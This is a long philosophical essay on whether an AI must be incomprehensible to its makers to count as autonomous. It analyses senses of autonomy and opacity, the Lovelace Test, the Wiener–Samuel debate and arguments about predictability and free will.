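# Must an artificial intelligence be incomprehensible to humans to count as autonomous?

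## What "autonomous" and "incomprehensible" can mean

The opacity thesis is the claim that an artificial intelligence must be incomprehensible to humans to count as autonomous. The reasoning is that a machine whose makers understand it completely only carries out what they built into it, so they could not fully understand a truly independent one. The thesis has three readings, which differ in strength. On the constitutive reading, opacity is part of what autonomy is, as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. On the evidential reading, opacity is a sign of autonomy, so makers who are baffled by their machine have some reason to think it acts for itself. On the correlational reading, the two merely tend to occur together, perhaps because one cause, such as very large-scale training, produces both.

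Different facts would refute each reading. The constitutive reading makes opacity necessary for autonomy, so one autonomous machine that people fully understood would refute it, even an imaginary one if the description is coherent. Opaque machines with no autonomy would not refute it, because it doesn't make opacity sufficient. Many such machines would count against the evidential reading, which needs opacity to be more likely among autonomous machines than among the rest (P(opaque | autonomous) > P(opaque | not autonomous)). A mere correlation due to a common cause satisfies that inequality too, and the difference appears only once an observer knows the cause. If training at scale explains both properties, someone who already knows how large a machine's training was learns nothing more about its autonomy from finding it opaque.

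### Senses of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and people now use it in very different ways. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports no consensus on its definition and finds separate traditions in philosophy, psychology, law, robotics and self-driving vehicles.

Engineers usually use "autonomy" to mean operational autonomy, the ability to work for long stretches without human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a fair amount of this autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the agent works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose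 from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably do not account for all of it. Users' habits also matter. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each step about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure passes 40%.

That already counts against one version of the opacity thesis. When a user switches off step-by-step approval, the machine gains operational autonomy without becoming harder to understand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a similar military case. An opaque program that identifies objects can report to a human who decides what to do next, or it can be part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and it is equally opaque in both cases.

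Goal autonomy is having or revising aims that the makers did not set. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) finds the engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak" and reserves the term "full autonomy" for an agent that decides its own goal. A self-driving car chooses its manoeuvres but not whether to drive. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025; working paper, updated July 2026) find that most present systems are similar, in that humans still supply most of the goals and the machines choose sub-goals and plans. They describe agency through seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, by which they mean exercising the other six without outside control.

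AI companions, chatbots that people keep for company, come closer to counting as autonomous. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes designs in which a timer wakes the model, which then chooses what to do. One user had set up the wake-up herself, and her companion researched a school she had once mentioned: "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The companion still seemed autonomous to her, even though she knew how the wake-up worked. But the study concerns perceived autonomy, and choosing an errand within a role that someone else designed is a limited form of goal-setting.

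Many writers on advanced AI have thought that a machine could not change its own final goal, for a reason that Totschnig calls the finality argument. A rational agent judges every action by its final goal, and changing that goal would make achieving it less likely, so the agent never changes it. Totschnig answers that a goal has no content apart from the agent's understanding of the world. Suppose a machine has the goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and has turned all the paper and all the people who might use paper clips into more wire. Whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip depends on what the machine takes a paper clip to be, and that may change as it learns. Totschnig also argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need some value to justify them, and would adopt only goals it found valid. This second argument is weaker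 than Totschnig takes it to be, because a machine might understand what makes a goal valid to humans and still go on making paper clips.

If the machine stopped making clips because it could find no value that they served, it would have rational autonomy, because it would govern its conduct by reasons it could state and endorse. A machine whose aims changed through a memory fault would have aims that its makers did not set, but it would not have rational autonomy. The existing machines closest to rational autonomy are old-fashioned symbolic programs that can inspect and amend their own explicit, sentence-like rules. The business ethicists John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim make intelligible reasons a condition of autonomy, which is the reverse of the thesis that autonomy requires opacity.

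Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, puts these senses on one scale by treating autonomy as control over oneself, which comes in degrees. Wheeler starts from three questions that the philosopher Margaret Boden asks of any agent: how far its own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms organised themselves without an outside designer imposing them, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. The answers place the agent in a three-dimensional "autonomy space". Wheeler thinks full autonomy also requires an agent to arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of evidence. None of these conditions requires the agent to be hard to understand, but the first two could make it so, since two machines that leave the factory identical will diverge as their histories do, and their designer will know less and less about either.

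A rival tradition starts from living things. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) hold that an autonomous agent must produce and sustain itself, that its resulting needs must set its own standards of good and bad, and that it must be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets these conditions. Its metabolism uses the sugar to build and maintain the bacterium itself, so sugar is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. Language models don't meet them, because people and power stations keep them running, their standards come from a training target chosen by engineers, and they wait for a prompt. The third objection is weaker now that AI companions start on timers, and Barandiaran and Almendros themselves allow that turning a model into an agent partly meets it. But the first two still hold, so on this view no present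 language model is autonomous, however hard it is to understand. Barandiaran and Almendros think that the workings of both language models and bacterial cells exceed human scale.

### Senses of "incomprehensible"

Behaviour is unpredictable when observers cannot predict it, and inexplicable when, even afterwards, they cannot give a mechanistic explanation, which identifies the parts and processes that caused it. A system is uninterpretable when nobody can give a reasons explanation, which makes sense of what the system does by attributing beliefs, aims or reasons to it.

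Writers often shift from one sense to another. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) infers that an opaque system is always at least partly unpredictable to its users because they don't know how it works. This does not hold in every particular case, since a doctor who has no idea how a well-tested scan reader works can still predict that it will flag an obvious tumour.

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen 2022) gives the most usable definition of opacity, though its title refers to the autonomy of the people whom algorithms judge, not that of the algorithms. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On Vaassen's account, X causally explains Y if changing X while holding the other causes fixed goes along with a change in Y or in its probability. For example, poor references explain an applicant's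 rejection if better ones would have got the applicant the job. Someone who knows that turning a knob raises the volume grasps a causal explanation without knowing the wiring, so a system can be transparent at one level of abstraction (the set of features an observer chooses to take into account) and opaque at another.

Because the definition mentions a person, anyone who calls a machine opaque needs to say to whom it is opaque. Vaassen lists three sources of opacity: a company may keep its system secret, the people affected may lack the training to follow an explanation, or even experts may be unable to understand the system. Only the last has much to do with the opacity thesis. Opacity also depends on the time. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to someone at a given time if that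 person does not then know all the elements that matter. If autonomy consisted in this kind of opacity, a machine could lose its autonomy because someone published a paper explaining how it works.

The opacity may hold only in practice or also in principle. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone when that person's nature makes it impossible for them to gain the missing knowledge. Greif takes even this impossibility to mean only that real people have no realistic way to gain that knowledge, not that gaining it is impossible in every possible world.

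Neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, show why the distinction matters. A network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple curve f: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights start out random. In training, engineers run examples through the network, measure its error L, compute how changing each weight would affect that error, and move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

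The owner of a finished network can print any weight and record every activation, the numbers that pass between units during a run. But no programmer chose any weight to represent anything, and whatever the network has learned is spread across a great many weights. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3 needs about 350 trillion operations to read an essay and write a short summary. A person doing one operation every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would take about 500 million years.

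Interpretability researchers look for shorter descriptions. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability as explaining what AI systems do in terms that humans can understand. Mechanistic interpretability does this by studying a system's internals. Some researchers trace algorithms, while others use tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to find patterns of activation that represent things. Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Researchers need to identify whole propositions and the system's attitude to them, because believing that a war has begun is different from wanting one. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" of a system's relevant beliefs and goals over time, which would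 turn a mechanistic explanation into one that gives the system's reasons.

### Four test cases

A roulette wheel is unpredictable to gamblers, though the physics of the ball explains each result well enough afterwards. It is also uninterpretable, because it has no aims to find, yet nobody thinks it is autonomous. An agent can even become unpredictable by giving up control. Wheeler notes that a rational agent may leave a decision to chance so that a rival cannot anticipate it.

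A thermostat is fully comprehensible. Its owner can predict it, an electrician can explain it, and Chalmers is willing to say that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. It has limited operational autonomy, because it runs all winter without direction, but no goal autonomy, because its owner sets the target temperature.

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, further illustrates how these senses differ. It did not choose to play chess, but it learned by playing against itself and, as Chai and Railton describe, came up with entirely novel moves. A weaker player cannot predict its next move but can confidently predict who will win, because the aim of winning makes sense of the whole game. AlphaZero is therefore unpredictable move by move and hard to explain mechanistically, but easy to interpret.

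A close friend is nearly the opposite of the roulette wheel. People often know what a friend will order, whom the friend will forgive and why, but almost nothing about the friend's neurons. Yet the friend has goal autonomy and rational autonomy if anyone does. Vaassen points out that reports on job applications cite what the committee thought of the candidate, never its members' brain states. Chai and Railton call large networks "famously opaque" and add that the human psyche is opaque too, even to its owner.

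Pairing each sense of autonomy with each sense of incomprehensibility gives nine different claims, here in their constitutive form.

| | Unpredictable | Inexplicable | Uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operational autonomy** | A machine works unsupervised only if nobody can foretell what it will do. | A machine works unsupervised only if nobody can trace what caused its behaviour. | A machine works unsupervised only if no aims make sense of its behaviour. |
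| **Goal autonomy** | A machine has its own aims only if nobody can foretell what it will do. | A machine has its own aims only if nobody can trace what caused its behaviour. | A machine has its own aims only if no aims make sense of its behaviour. |
| **Rational autonomy** | A machine acts on its own reasons only if nobody can foretell what it will do. | A machine acts on its own reasons only if nobody can trace what caused its behaviour. | A machine acts on its own reasons only if no reasons make sense of its behaviour. |

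The thermostat is a counterexample to every claim in the top row. The friend is also a problem for the other two claims about prediction, unless prediction has to be far more exact than friends ever manage. The claims about uninterpretable machines with aims or reasons of their own seem nearly contradictory. They are coherent only if the machines have such aims or reasons but humans lack the concepts to recognise them.

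The two remaining claims tie goal autonomy and rational autonomy to inexplicable behaviour. If "inexplicable" refers to mechanism, the friend is not a counterexample to either claim, because nobody can trace the friend's choices through the brain. The case does not settle whether the friend would still be autonomous if neuroscience could fully explain those choices.

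## The argument that a machine acting for itself would baffle its designers

People who think an independent machine would baffle its designers usually start from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated Luigi Menabrea's French account of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, and added notes. In one of them she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace did not say that a machine which did originate something would be hard to understand, but that conclusion is easy to draw from her remark. If machines do only what people know how to order, a machine that went beyond its orders would seem to go beyond what its makers knew.

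The mathematician Alan Turing took up Lovelace's remark in 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test. Delacroix (2021) traces his response in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*. Turing recast the objection as the claim that a computer can never take us by surprise, and answered that computers frequently surprised him because his own calculations were often hurried or incomplete. In a BBC broadcast the next year, he went further and said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he "should be inclined to say that the machine had originated something". The alternative was to hold that the behaviour had been implicit in the program, so that the originality was entirely the programmers'.

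Turing's second answer to Lovelace in his 1950 paper is that machines might learn. He remarked that a learning machine's teacher will often know very little about what goes on inside it, though the teacher may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. His first answer concerned machines that surprise their programmers and so are unpredictable, but a learning machine may be fairly predictable and still inexplicable to its teacher. Later versions of the argument mostly depend on this second kind of incomprehensibility.

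### Surprise and origination

Delacroix objects that surprising someone is different from originating something. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows the friend. An attentive mother can't anticipate everything her toddler will do in a day, but she doesn't call all of it original. Delacroix considers Turing's surprise at his own sums trivial because it showed only that his prediction had failed. Other surprises make people reconsider how they understand something, but even these bear on whether a machine thinks only if they come partly from whoever produced them trying to be original.

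Delacroix's main example is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced experts to rethink widely shared strategic assumptions. She still denies that AlphaGo originated anything, because the move was one of a vast number that the rules already allowed. In her view, the experts did the originating when they saw what the move called into question. She argues that to originate something, an agent must be able to question and change the rules it works under, and must understand other people's expectations well enough to challenge them while remaining intelligible.

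The rainbow and the theorem show that surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for origination. Her verdict on AlphaGo is less secure. Human masters also play only moves that the rules allow, and a proof stays within its axioms whether a person or an AI finds it. If staying inside a fixed set of possibilities ruled out origination, human players and mathematicians would hardly ever originate anything. Her better reason is that AlphaGo did not try to interpret what anyone expected. But if origination requires interpreting expectations, an originator must be at least partly intelligible to its audience, which is a problem for anyone arguing that a machine that originates things must be opaque.

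### The checkers program

By the late 1950s there was a real learning machine to argue about. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played checkers (draughts) and got better with experience. As Wiener explains in *God and Golem, Inc*, such a program gives each legal move a score and plays the move with the highest. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

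where the factors f measure things like pieces won or lost, freedom to move and command of the board, and each weight w sets how much a factor counts. A program that learns stops from time to time, goes through the record of past games and looks for the weights that best match the games it won as opposed to those it lost. Then it plays on with the new weights.

Suppose a program chooses moves by counting 4 points for a captured piece and 1 for each move left open. A move that captures a piece and leaves two moves open scores 4 + 2 = 6, and a move that captures nothing but leaves five open scores 5, so the program captures the piece. If the program then lowers the weight for captures from 4 to 2 based on its record of games, the scores become 4 and 5, and it chooses the other move. This may surprise its opponent, but anyone who prints out the weights can see why the choice changed.

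The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) cited programs like Samuel's to dispute the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and so they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. He conceded that the list of factors the programs weighed was fixed, but their originality was in their tactics and the detailed weighting. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's program never lived up to its billing, but Wiener's argument requires only a program that outplays its author.

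Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, be able to comprehend "sooner or later" the behaviour of any machine they can build. He worried that this might take years or generations, and that by then the machine would have finished its task. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Nothing about the factory is mysterious, and its owner could stop it at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener thought that automatic programming made this problem worse, because designers and operators lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

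Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He wrote that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

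Samuel was right about the program's aim, since he wanted it to win and it had no other aim. The weights are a harder case because, although they derive from his aim and his learning rule, he did not choose them, and they depended on games that nobody had played when he wrote the rule. When a general orders a lieutenant to take a hill, the lieutenant's plan derives from the general's intention but still belongs to the lieutenant. So Samuel needed a further reason why derived intentions could not also belong to the machine, and his choice between magic and illusion doesn't supply one. Many philosophers think that human choices have ordinary physical causes and still belong to the people who make them.

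Neither man's position supports the opacity thesis. Wiener thought that machines could slip out of human control even if people could eventually understand every one of them. Samuel thought that machines had no will of their own, and greater complexity, which makes a machine harder to understand, did not change his mind. Two decades later, in comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval its statement that the dangers of machines are not those of "an independent will". He noted that computers had become more complex since that paper but that its conclusion was still valid. He also called Wiener's later fears "almost paranoid".

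### The Lovelace Test

The designer's ignorance became an explicit criterion in 2001. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, complained that the Turing test rewards trickery, since people who build programs to pass it know very well that they are only trying to fool the judges. They proposed a test that looks at the relation between a system, its output and its human architect. As Riedl (2014) restates it in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, an artificial agent a, designed by h, passes if and only if:

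- a outputs o;
- a's outputting o results from processes that a can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
- neither h nor anyone else with the same knowledge and resources can explain how a produced o.

The second clause excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015), a blog post, quotes an example from Bringsjord and colleagues. A robot on a car assembly line attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake, and some designers see the result as the first step towards a new kind of car. The robot gets no credit, because it has not "taken it upon itself to originate something". That phrase is as much about autonomy as about creativity, which makes the test relevant to the opacity thesis even though Bringsjord and colleagues were asking about minds. The blogger wonders who should get the credit instead, since the designers neither had the idea nor built the prototype. Delacroix's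 answer about the Go experts also applies here, and it implies that the designers originated the new car when they saw what the misplaced tyre could be.

The third clause covers more than the actual designer. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) gives a shorter version that mentions only the designer, under which a program could pass because its designer had forgotten how it worked. The longer wording prevents this, because someone else with the same knowledge could still explain the output. It also lets the designer use whatever tools were available for building the machine. But it sets no time limit and does not define what counts as an explanation.

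Samuel's checkers program fails the test. It outputs moves and can repeat the process that produced them, but Samuel could explain any move from the position, the factors, the current weights and the games that had produced those weights. The program fails even though it could beat and surprise him, so the test sets a much stricter standard than Turing's remark in the broadcast.

A present-day language model is harder to judge. Suppose it writes a short story at a user's request. It easily meets the first clause. It also meets the second, because although it usually picks each word partly at random, from probabilities that the network computes, this is how it normally works and not a hardware fault. Whether it meets the third depends on how much an explanation has to contain. Its developers know what error the training reduced and how the network does its arithmetic. They can also change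 a word of the request and see how the story changes, which is enough for a causal explanation on Vaassen's account. They would find it much harder to say what in the network made it end the story with a funeral instead of a wedding. If the third clause requires that much detail, many language models pass today. But so does an ordinary image classifier whose developers can't say how its weights combine to recognise a cat, and nobody thinks the label "cat" is an original contribution.

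### Bringsjord's defence and Riedl's revision

In Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?*, an interview on a website that promotes human exceptionalism, Bringsjord grants that today's networks are black boxes and so seem to satisfy one of his criteria. He replies that people know the function a network is learning even when they don't know how it learned it. Anyone can say what it means for a car to stay in its lane. Perfect play at Go can also be defined, so AlphaGo "is not a true contender", however mysterious its moves. A novel would be different, because nobody has an algorithm for producing the sentences of a good novelist.

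This accounts for the car and the cat but not the language model, because nobody can write down the function that maps a request to a good story. Bringsjord chose fiction for that reason.

He gives a second reply in *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, a Mind Matters interview from when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He argues that black boxes do not count because people set up the learning process and knew what data went into it. In his view, to pass, a machine must produce a remarkable work that nothing before it anticipated, and everyone who knows anything about the system must examine all the details and swear that "we have no clue how the machine is doing this".

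But people can know what went into a thing without being able to explain what came out. Bakers made good bread for centuries from ingredients they had chosen themselves, without knowing what yeast was. "No clue" is also an extremely demanding standard. Bringsjord's own example of truly new work is Marcel Proust's prose, and Proust's biographers have plenty of clues about how he came to write it. If a partial explanation is enough to rule out a machine's originality, it should rule out Proust's too.

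Bringsjord also says that a game-playing machine fails if there is an algorithm that can "crank it out". Computers do everything by running algorithms, so this condition, taken literally, rules out every computer, including one that wrote the novel he says would impress him. Bringsjord has a separate argument based on his belief that some human thinking cannot be reduced to algorithms. If he is right, machines lack something that people have, but that would be true whether or not the machines baffled their designers.

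Some of his supporting evidence is also out of date. He said that no machine could turn a single sentence into a coherent 500-word story, which language models now do routinely. He also said that the frontiers of mathematics were out of reach, but AI has since found major proofs there.

Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, raises the opposite worry, that no machine could pass the original test. He argues that anyone with the resources to build a machine could also explain its output, given enough time, and that even for a learning system one could work out what data would have produced the output. The bakers are a counterexample to the first claim, unless "enough time" includes the time needed to develop microbiology. Against the second, knowing what data would lead to a given story does not explain how the network turned the data into the story. Still, Riedl's objection does expose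 a gap in the test. It sets no time limit, so a designer who can't explain an output today might still explain it later. Wiener thought that people might understand every machine sooner or later, and if he was right, every machine would eventually fail the test.

Riedl also wanted a new test because the old one has no clear or measurable parameters, R&D World reports. In his Lovelace 2.0 Test, a human evaluator picks a type of artefact, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. Riedl's example is a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. The evaluator must accept the machine's output as a story that meets all the constraints, though it need not be beautiful. A referee vetoes demands that would be unrealistic for an average person.

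To compare machines, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the machine fails. Riedl scores the machine by the average round in which it fails, Σnᵢ/|H|, where nᵢ is the round in which it fails with evaluator i and H is the set of evaluators. A machine that fails in rounds 4, 6 and 8 with three evaluators scores 6.

In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator passed the test. A current language model could easily write the talking-cat story, but the test has no pass mark, so a sceptic can always add constraints. For the opacity thesis, the important change is that the test no longer involves the designer, so a machine that its makers understood completely could score as high as one that baffled them. The new test does not measure autonomy either, because a machine that ignored the request and wrote the story it preferred would fail in the first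 round.

### The argument premise by premise

With its steps written out, the argument from Lovelace to the opacity thesis runs like this:

1. An AI is autonomous only if it originates some of what it does.
2. If the designers can explain how the AI produced something, it originated with them and not with the AI.
3. If the designers cannot explain how the AI produced something, no other human can.
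4. So an autonomous AI does some things that no human can explain.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Premise 1 is false of operational autonomy. Delacroix gives the example of a pupil who has mastered long division and can work alone all afternoon without originating anything. The premise is more plausible for goal autonomy, but having an aim that the makers did not set is not quite the same as originating one. Someone who becomes a nurse because her mother was one has adopted an existing aim and made it her own. An AI might likewise pick up an aim from a user or from its training text. The premise holds for goal autonomy only if "originate" includes adopting an aim that somebody else already had.

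The argument depends mainly on premise 2, and the checkers program is a good reason to doubt it. Samuel could explain the weights once he had the record of games, but he had not chosen them and could not have written them down beforehand, which is why he needed a learning rule. In Bringsjord's account of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, the machine had trouble keeping its king safe against Garry Kasparov, so its engineers worked out an answer with the chess master Joel Benjamin and put it into the program. The designers of both programs could explain the behaviour, but only Deep Blue's had supplied it themselves. Being able to explain something is therefore a poor guide to having originated it, just as a teacher may see exactly how a pupil arrived at a clever proof without being the one who came up with it.

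The same premise makes a machine's status depend on who built it. Suppose two companies train networks with the same data and settings and end up with exact copies, but only the first company has researchers who can trace how the network chooses its endings. On premise 2, the endings originate with the first company's designers, while the second company's machine may have originated the same endings itself. A defender could count only what the designers knew when they finished, but then careless teams would tend to build more autonomous machines than careful ones. Or the defender could require that no designer could ever explain the output, however much they learned. A machine's status would then stay fixed, but nobody could ever confirm that a machine had met the condition.

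Premise 3 is doubtful too, because designers are not always the people who understand a machine best. Benjamin could help Deep Blue's engineers because he understood better than they did why its play was going wrong. Wiener noticed that a human opponent can't help forming a view of a machine's "chess personality", and will find a program with fixed weights rigid and one that learns much less so. An opponent can make sense of the play in this way while knowing nothing about the code. That would not satisfy someone who wants every step of the mechanism explained, but it shows that a machine can baffle its designers without baffling everyone.

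A defender could fall back on the evidential reading and replace premise 2 with something like its converse: if designers cannot explain an output that the machine can repeat, the machine probably originated it. The Lovelace Test contains a stronger version, since its "if and only if" makes the designers' failure to explain sufficient as well as necessary. The weaker version has some merit, because designers who have written a behaviour in by hand can usually say so, and their bafflement is therefore a reason to think that they did not.

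But machines often baffle people for more ordinary reasons, such as the length of a calculation or an undiscovered bug. Bringsjord points out that if a simple search program ran fast enough, "no human is going to be able to comprehend how it does anything". A person could follow any single step, and the only difficulty is the number of steps. Likewise, someone would need 500 million years to work through GPT-3's summary of an essay by hand because the calculation is so long, whoever originated the summary. The robot that misplaced the tyre could also baffle everyone for years if the cause was a software bug that nobody found. It would repeat the mistake on every car, with no hardware fault, and would then pass the Lovelace Test.

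An output can also come from somebody the designers have never heard of. Suppose a language model prints a fine sonnet, the same one whenever anyone asks for a sonnet, and its developers have no idea how it does so. They might think the model originated the poem until one of them finds it on an obscure website, where a human poet had posted it before the training began. Bringsjord would want them to check for stored passages of this kind before declaring a pass, and he is right. But they then learn who originated the sonnet from the check and not from their bafflement, which would have been just as great if the model had composed it.

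## Whether being predictable rules out being autonomous

The argument from Lovelace depends on whether designers can explain what a machine has done. A related argument depends on whether they could have foreseen it:

1. Whatever a designer can foresee a machine doing is the designer's doing.
2. A machine's autonomous acts are not its designer's doing.
3. So a designer cannot foresee a machine's autonomous acts.

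The conclusion follows, and the second premise is hard to dispute for a machine with goal autonomy, so most of the disagreement is about the first. That premise requires foresight alone to make an outcome someone's doing. This seems right for simple devices such as an alarm clock, where someone who sets it for seven can foresee that it will ring then, and the ringing is that person's doing. But the person also intended it to ring, so the example doesn't show that foresight is enough.

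### Foresight and intention

The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in which a person is both highly predictable and highly autonomous. Diana is a goddess in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Because she knows the state of the universe and its laws, she can work out which atoms to combine into a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man. Thirty years later, he thinks carefully, decides that a certain action is best and performs it, bringing about the event Diana wanted.

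Mele uses the case in an argument about free will in general. The argument is that Ernie does not act freely, and that the way he came to act differs in no important respect from the way anyone comes to act in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe acts freely. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, argues that there is an important difference. The foreseeability argument raises a narrower question, which is what makes Ernie's action look like Diana's doing.

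Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, removes Diana from the story. John and Mary use contraception correctly, it fails, and they decide to have the baby. Their son Ernie also lives in a deterministic universe and performs the same kind of action at thirty, and nothing obvious undermines his freedom. If an astronomer on a distant planet calculated, at Ernie's conception, everything he would ever do, that would not make the action the astronomer's. Foresight alone is therefore not enough to undermine Ernie's freedom.

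A defender can reply that the premise is about designers, who help to bring about what they foresee. Suppose instead that Diana makes the original zygote because Mary wants a child, and that Diana knows what Ernie will do in thirty years but doesn't care either way. Her part in his action looks much like an ordinary parent's. Parents have a child even though they can be almost certain that the child will lie to someone one day, and the lies are still the child's own.

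Ernie's action looks most like Diana's doing when she picks his atoms in order to get it. Her intention and her power to carry it out matter more than her foresight. That suggests a better premise, which is that whatever a designer intends a machine to do, and can make sure it does, is the designer's doing. But this premise supports only the conclusion that designers do not arrange a machine's autonomous acts on purpose. They might still foresee every one of them. Suppose engineers find in testing that their assistant steers every conversation towards chess. Nobody wanted this, but after a week they can predict it with confidence. If the assistant has an aim here, its makers can predict that aim even though they did not set it.

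Todd's *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise* gives foresight a larger role. Todd asks why Diana, if she gave Ernie free will, isn't worried that he will use it in ways she doesn't like. He takes her lack of worry as a sign that Ernie is not free to do otherwise. Ernie may lack that freedom, but it is less clear that autonomy requires it. Someone who leaves a purse with a scrupulously honest friend isn't worried either, and the friend's honesty doesn't make them less autonomous. Todd himself suggests that people are more confident that Ernie could not have done otherwise than that he is not responsible.

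Mickelson offers a different explanation of why Ernie might lack free will, which is that he had no say in his own constitution and so did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. On this account, deterministic laws are not what makes him unfree. Diana's foresight isn't either, because an Ernie whose parents conceived him by accident would not have created himself any more than Diana's Ernie did. A machine would not have created itself either, however much it surprised its builders.

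### Unpredictability without odds

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) makes the best case for requiring unpredictability. He grants that unpredictability is not the same as free will, but he tends to think that free will requires it. He asks why we should not "admit that we now fully understand what makes this system tick" if an outsider could predict the system completely in practice, not only in principle.

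Aaronson thinks freedom requires Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which nobody can reliably express as a probability. For example, almost anyone would put the chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now at about 50%, but there is no such agreed figure for the chance that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years. Radioactive decay does not qualify. Nobody can predict when an atom will decay, but physicists know the odds exactly, and Aaronson sees no freedom in obeying known odds. He excludes the weather for a similar reason, because forecasters can arguably give well-calibrated probabilities for it.

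Partial predictability doesn't trouble Aaronson much. He wrote a crude program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time. He thinks a machine could predict most people's dinner orders, and even which socks they would choose, without damaging their sense of freedom much, provided it kept missing their life-changing decisions. He worries instead about a machine that predicts all of someone's choices, or gives exactly the right odds for them, and lets the person check the predictions afterwards.

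Aaronson's reason is that nobody could tell such a predictor apart from a second copy of the person. Alice might base a choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name had an even number of letters, so a predictor that never failed would need to contain nearly everything about her. Copies raise hard questions. If a machine scans Alice, builds a copy of her on Mars and destroys the original, has she travelled or died? The only hope Aaronson sees of avoiding such questions is that nobody can copy a mind perfectly.

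Physics might prevent anyone from copying a brain well enough to predict it. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. If tiny quantum details that go back to the early universe affect which neurons fire, no scanner could record everything relevant about a brain without disturbing it. Aaronson presents this as speculation that neuroscience could refute, and says he remains sceptical of it himself.

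Anyone with an ordinary program's code, its inputs and the random numbers it used can run it again and get the same output. Aaronson thinks that even a program that passed the Turing test would look "crude and automaton-like" to someone who could read, trace and copy its code. He also concludes that deleting one of many copies of an emulated human brain would be at worst like damaging property, because someone could restore it from a backup, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder.

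Aaronson's condition applies to neural networks as much as to thermostats. A company with a spare copy of its language model can predict the model's output by running the copy, even if nobody there can explain that output. So being incomprehensible to its makers is not enough for a machine to meet the condition. If the condition is right, no program on a standard computer has this kind of freedom by itself, however large or hard to follow the program is.

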